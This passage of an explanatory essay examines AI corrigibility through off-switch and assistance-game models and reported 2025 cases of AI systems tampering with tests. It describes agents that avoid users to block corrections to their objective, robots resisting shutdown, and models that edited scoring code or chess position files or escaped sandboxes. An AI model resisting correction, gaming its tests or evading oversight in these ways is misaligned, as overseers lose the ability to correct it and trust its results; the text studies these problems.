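If a fault such as a loose cable corrupts the recorded costs, engineers can correct them when the objective is hand-written. Before training the critic, they can discard the recorded costs and score the stored states again with a trusted copy of the function. They can't do this if they have only the rewards that the environment supplied.

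When an objective reads a world model, its ranking of plans can reverse if the model stores the same facts differently, as the kitchen robot's did after the rotation. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that foresees this and judges the result by its present objective may have a reason to stop its world model from changing. It would then impose on itself a stricter form of the slowed learning that Leventov wanted engineers to impose.

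Alternatively, the agent could update the objective along with the model so that the score keeps its meaning, but it would have to rewrite the module, which the lock is meant to prevent. An agent that ignores how a new model would change its later choices has no reason to do either, but it also has no motive to keep the objective tied to the right concept.

### Resisting a correction

Everitt and colleagues compare agents that push objects into a goal area in a small grid world. The designers want diamonds, but the objective they installed rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. On two other squares, the agent can itself reverse the reward for rocks or diamonds.

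| Agent | Best behaviour by its own standard |
|---|---|
| Maximises the score it will receive | makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present objective and foresees the effect of a correction | avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses its present objective and ignores that effect | doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds once corrected |
| Tries to learn what the user wants | goes to the user first, then gathers diamonds |

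The agent that avoids the user has the same property that kept the realistic robot from editing itself. A far-sighted version of the cleaning robot whose camera can't see under the rug would have it too. Its objective subtracts 1 point for sweeping dust under the rug and 7 for vacuuming. If the owner installs a corrected objective, the robot will vacuum every day, which scores 6 points lower per day under the present objective. Keeping the owner away from the update port is therefore worth up to 180 points over 30 days.

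Agents that ignore the effect of a correction don't resist it, but they may waste effort. One might spend a week pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend the next week pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design depends on whether it matters more to protect the objective from accidents or to let the user change it. For the first household robots, letting the user change it seems more important, since their objectives will almost certainly leave something out.

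If the manufacturer has locked itself out as well, people can no longer correct the objective and can only switch the robot off. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents with a shutdown button, if they meet some conditions that seem innocuous, will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they lose something by doing so.

### An agent that is unsure of its objective

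Stuart Russell and his colleagues propose dropping the known objective. In an *assistance game*, the agent's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it doesn't know and must learn from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) analyzes when such an agent would let a person switch it off.

Suppose the robot is thinking of throwing out a box of old letters. This is worth 10 to the owner if she wants the space and −10 if she treasures the letters. The robot can throw the box out at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. With *U* for the value of the action and π(*U*) for the probability that she allows it, the robot's incentive to wait is

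$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

If the robot is 60 per cent sure that she wants the space, acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because she stops the robot when she does not want the space. The incentive to wait is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs one time in ten |
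|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | **6** | **5** |
| 95% | 9 | **9.5** | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives if the person is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the person is fallible, a confident robot does better by going ahead, and sometimes it should. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let her switch it off.

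Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is no use to them. Asking also has to leave the owner no worse off, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If the interruption lowers her payoff by 1, the robot that is 95 per cent sure throws the letters out without asking, even though she never makes mistakes.

This design still has a hand-written fixed part, but that part is now a rule for what a person's behaviour reveals about her preferences. Everitt and colleagues note that the designer has to specify this rule because, in their model, the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the rule from data. The robot also needs trained perception to recognise that the owner is reaching for the switch.

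*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how a designer's mistake can make a robot ignore human instructions. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and half of the time the result is worth −50 to her. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average and all the others together add at most 1.9, so the average is negative. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

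If programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues that obedience should depend on one small verified module rather than on every part of the robot's reasoning being right. This is a good argument for a fixed module, but for a much simpler module than LeCun's, because it has to carry out an order and doesn't have to judge a scene. The module still fails if the faulty robot can find a way to avoid the button.

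The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The code suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version is running. The payoffs for running the code are:

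| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, a user on 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code there is worth −1 on average. A user on 2.0 agrees, for an average of 2, so the overall value is 1. If the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the value rises to 1.75. Bypassing the user is therefore in the user's interest, which is reassuring in this game but makes it harder to treat every bypass as a warning sign. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

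Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be sure to learn people's actual preferences. The robot can also lose its motive to defer once it has learned all it can by watching people, because it would learn nothing new by asking them. By then it will do what they want anyway if its rule for interpreting them is right, but an off switch is mainly for cases where something is wrong.

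### Systems that have altered their scores

In 2025, AI systems began to interfere with their own tests in ways outsiders could document. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that recent models had sometimes modified the tests or scoring code on programming tasks, or found the answer the scorer was using. Palisade Research told reasoning models to beat a strong chess engine, and some edited the file that stored the position. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face got out of their sandboxes, so a separate sandbox may not be enough to protect the scoring program.

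These incidents show that capable systems can recognise that they can change a scoring program. A builder who stores a cost module where the agent has permission to write can't assume the agent won't find it.

The cases in which language models altered their test scores are much weaker evidence about agents with a separate objective. Those models' tendencies are in their weights, and the scores they altered belonged to the test. A model may cheat on a test without planning for future reward, either because similar tricks earned reward in training or because it takes an instruction to win too literally.

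Experiments with planners such as DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC haven't tested the theory either. These planners' world models predict how blocks and robot arms move, but they don't model the computer that runs the planner, so they can't represent a plan to edit the cost. A proper test would need a world model that included the planner's own cost module, as the grid of rocks and diamonds does on a small scale.
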